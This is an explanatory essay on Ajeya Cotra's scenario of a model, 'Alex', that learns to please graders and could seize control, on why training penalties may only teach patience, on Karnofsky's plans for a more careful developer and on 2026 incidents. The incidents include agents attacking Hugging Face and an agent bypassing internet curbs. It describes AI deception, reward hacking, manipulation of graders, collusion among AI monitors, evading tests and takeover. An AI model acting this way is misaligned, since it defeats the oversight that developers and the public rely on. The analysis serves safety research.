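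Better instructions have a similar weakness. GPT-3 tended to answer more accurately when its prompt described it as a wise adviser, so Magma might tell Alex to act as a very wise and ethical person would. A model that understands its graders would do what ordinary people *imagine* such a person would do.

Requiring Alex to justify its actions should work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration often takes little effort and settles the question. In economics or policy, graders would have to weigh less conclusive evidence, and the most persuasive argument is not always the correct one. Debate and related methods try to split a hard question into parts so simple that everybody would answer them correctly. In 2022, Cotra knew of no working version. The only systematic study of debate she was aware of, which used people in place of models, had found that dishonest debaters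 often had a winning strategy. Her objection is weaker for mathematics and coding, where programs can check results.

More varied training data would leave Alex less sure who was grading it, so it might manipulate people less. But some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone.

In adversarial training, Magma would stage situations that tempt Alex to misbehave and penalise it when it does. The *Appendices* compare these to sting operations. Alex would probably pass up some real opportunities because it couldn't tell them from staged ones. However, trainers can stage only what they can think of, and a model that does original research will learn things no person knows.

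Finally, Magma could go back and penalise misconduct that had earned a good score. As with the cruder tricks, Cotra expects Alex to learn only to avoid misconduct that people might later discover.

All six replies depend on the assumption that Alex is already working out what will be rewarded. If it isn't, the same measures might change what it comes to want. Inoculation prompting gives some support for this, because a simple change of instructions affected how the model generalised, not only which behaviour was rewarded. But the result may not hold for a system as capable as Alex.

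### Whether penalties teach patience

If Alex tries to seize control too early and Magma stops it, then under the naive safety effort Magma gives the attempt a very low score, looks for similar cases and trains against them. Cotra expects this to make Alex more patient. Nobody could apply the penalty after a successful coup, so Magma can penalize only failed attempts.

Penalties can still be useful. Suppose a training run is equally likely to produce any of three dispositions, and every opportunity in the laboratory appears to offer a 60% chance of success. Penalties then eliminate the only disposition of the three that acts on a 60% chance.

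| Disposition | Probability before penalties | Probability after penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Never tries to seize control | 33% | 50% |
| Tries if the chance of success is over 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Tries if the chance of success is over 99% | 33% | 50% |

The probability of a dangerous model falls from 67% to 50%, while the number of visible attempts falls to zero. The penalties have helped, but much less than one would infer from the lack of visible attempts. The probability would be higher if the penalties turned every impatient model into a patient one, which is closer to what Cotra expects, and lower if they taught some of those models to stop trying. Cotra doesn't establish how often each would happen.

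A commenter thought Magma would probably never see a failed takeover attempt. By waiting, Alex would only get slightly lower reward for some months or years, while it could lose far more by failing. This is plausible for a very capable planner that is good at judging its chances. Weaker models are more likely to misjudge their chances, so early warnings are most likely to come from systems that are not yet very dangerous.

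The same problem makes the evidence hard to interpret. If researchers train out a fault and never see anything like it again, the correction may have generalised well, or the model may have learned to anticipate their tests. Cotra thought the two sides could argue for years over the same observations, because nobody can safely give a model a real chance to overpower civilisation and see what it does.

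### Doubts about the story

One commenter, taking the viewpoint of an optimistic machine-learning researcher, found the deployment the least believable part. The commenter argued that executives at large technology companies were already terrified of releasing open-ended models that could affect the real world, because of lawsuits and bad publicity. Cotra's post gives two reasons this caution might not last. Useful models could cure diseases and confer a large economic or military advantage, which would create strong pressure to interpret ambiguous evidence optimistically. And if a company held back indefinitely, a rival might deploy something similar.

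Another commenter asked why a system that wants reward would need to control humanity, when controlling its data centre or the company would be enough and seemed much easier and less likely to get the system shut down. The answer in Cotra's post is that people would try to take the data centre back, so the system would have to be able to defend it. This answer holds for a system that wants high reward indefinitely. A system that wanted it only until the end of the episode could stop much sooner, which would be a serious incident but not a takeover.

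Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts raised broader doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that AI systems might follow heuristics rather than act as consistent maximisers, which is close to the case for narrow habits. She also questions whether most goals make taking over the world worthwhile. She has goals herself, such as romance, and doesn't think world conquest would be the best way to achieve them. She adds that similar reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual can, but have not destroyed everything of value.

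Her example about romance works partly because one person has almost no chance of conquering the world. Cotra's story is about what happens when success becomes likely, so the example doesn't refute it. It does show that a system with a goal will seek control only if it expects enough benefit to justify the effort. The comparison with corporations is harder to assess because corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report misconduct, whereas copies of one model might all share the same aims.

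This training method might also never produce a system this capable, because good feedback on research is slow and rare. The objection is weaker than it was in 2022 because AI systems can now complete longer tasks, but those tasks are still far shorter than an entire research programme. If people had to supply even a few of the steps, they would keep some understanding of the work and would lose control more slowly than in Cotra's story.

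### What a naive baseline can establish

Perhaps the most natural objection is that no real developer would behave like Magma. Cotra largely accepts this. She told a commenter that she had deliberately considered fairly naive strategies, to contrast them with more promising ones in later posts. In the same discussion she put her own probability of "doom" from AI at about 25%, which is compatible with her claim that takeover is "more likely than not" under her three assumptions. For example, someone who thinks takeover is 60% likely if the assumptions hold and 10% likely otherwise would arrive at 25% overall by giving the assumptions a 30% chance of holding.

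The baseline of no special precautions helps show which problems commercial incentives would fix by themselves. Developers would correct a model that insults customers because it loses them sales. But a model that would seize control if it could might be pleasant and reliable for years, so if Cotra is right, a developer who does only what a good product requires will leave this problem unsolved. The baseline can't show how likely takeover is with a more careful developer. It also can't show that the extra precautions would be very difficult, and Cotra says explicitly that she isn't claiming they would be.

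There is a risk of making her claim unfalsifiable, because if takeover never happens, somebody can always credit a specific countermeasure. It helps to decide in advance what counts as one. The *Appendices* list measures that go beyond taking good behaviour at face value:

- finding a training method with strong reasons to expect that it avoids the problem even in very powerful models
- training only models too weak to take control, and using their advice to reduce the danger from stronger ones
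- training models specifically not to take an apparent chance of takeover
- understanding a model's internal workings well enough to judge its motives
- teaching graders to resist manipulation, and having them reward honest procedures more than good results
- improving computer security
- setting different kinds of model to watch one another

The boundary is still blurry. Ordinary adversarial training counts as baseline, for example, while adversarial training aimed at takeover does not.

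### Karnofsky's more careful developer

Karnofsky's Magma has more techniques and a different attitude. If an audit finds that a model has been deceiving people, Magma concludes that its methods are failing, looks for fundamental improvements and warns other developers, rather than just penalising the deception and moving on.

Some of his measures address the problem of the clean record. Magma could pick a piece of AI-written code that had already passed as safe and spend 100 times the normal effort examining it. It could also develop a way to detect dishonesty inside a model and use it only for testing, because rewarding models for passing this check might train them to look honest on the inside too.

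Another of his tests uses a virtual world in which a model can either help weaker systems, as it was trained to do, or seize control. Magma promises to spend \$10 million running the world and then shut it down whatever happens, without penalising the model. A model that wants control has a reason to take it and reveal its aims, since it would gain from behaving well only if a later AI system rewarded it. The test would be less informative for a model that doesn't mind which AI system ends up in power, because it might give up control of the virtual world to help its successors.

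Karnofsky also favours adversarial training more than Cotra does, but he is very uncertain how much it would help. Magma might train out the worst 1% of behaviour it can find, then the worst 1% of what remains, and so on for five rounds. In one sense, that would remove all but $0.01^5$, or one ten-billionth, of the bad behaviour that training could reveal. He warns that the risk after deployment might not be that low, because the model would have opportunities that never came up in training.

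He also suggests that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make it much less profitable. That is true only if graders seldom accuse honest models. Suppose honest work scores 0.8, undetected deception scores 1, and graders catch 5% of deceptions. Whenever they think they have caught one, rightly or wrongly, they give a score of $-P$. If they wrongly accuse a fraction $a$ of honest attempts, the averages are

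$$\text{honest: } 0.8 - a(0.8 + P), \qquad \text{deceptive: } 1 - 0.05(1 + P).$$

| Honest attempts wrongly accused | Penalty $P$ needed to make honesty pay | Average score for honesty at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0.80 |
| 1% | about 4 | 0.75 |
| 4% | about 18 | 0.04 |
| 5% | No penalty is enough | – |

If graders wrongly accuse honest work of deception 4% of the time and a refusal scores 0, honest work earns barely more than refusing every task. Heavy penalties can make up for a low detection rate, but not for graders' inability to tell honesty from deception.

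Much of Karnofsky's plan depends on using AI systems to check one another. A model that reasons like the one it supervises may detect opportunities for deception that people miss. But people would still have to decide which system to believe when two disagreed, and systems with similar goals might protect each other. Magma could make such collusion harder by varying the systems' abilities, incentives and access to information.

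Even if the checks work, they may have to keep working while each generation of models helps train a slightly stronger one. If each of ten generations had a 2% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18%. Karnofsky hopes that capable systems would eventually find a more decisive solution.

He had little sympathy for estimates of the probability of takeover in this scenario that were below 10% or above 90%. He thought the outlook would be good if models seldom learned to play the training game, and very bad if they suddenly became far more capable than their supervisors. Cotra was also hopeful about carefully designed versions of debate and similar methods. She thought they would reduce the advantage of dishonesty but not remove it. With better tools for understanding models, she thought, training might come to favour honesty overall.

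### What developers did by late 2026

Real developers saw warning signs in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. In August, OpenAI said it had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking ability.

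A further pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools.

Cotra expected a naive developer to penalise the behaviour and carry on, rather than pause as happened here. But these pauses don't show that her "racing forward" assumption is false. That assumption is about whether developers stop before their models could defeat humanity, and a developer could pause for a few weeks several times and still reach that point. A pause is also not one of the measures on her list, though it gives a developer time to work on them.

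Sorted by Cotra's standard, the pauses and some measures described earlier look like this:

| What the developer did | Specific countermeasure? |
|---|---|
| Penalised reward hacking, as the *IQuest-Q1* developers did | No, because it corrects misconduct that people can see |
| Told a model in training that cheating was acceptable, as Anthropic and Redwood Research did | Borderline, because it aims to change what the model learns from reward, but only better behaviour shows that it works |
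| Suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests and then tested it, as Anthropic did | Yes, because it uses the model's internal workings to look behind its good behaviour |
| Paused reinforcement learning after an incident | Not by itself |

The 2026 incidents also differ from Cotra's story in their timing. Alex stays safely in the laboratory until Magma releases it. OpenAI's agents caused trouble outside the company while it was still training and testing them, so precautions that begin at deployment would have come too late.
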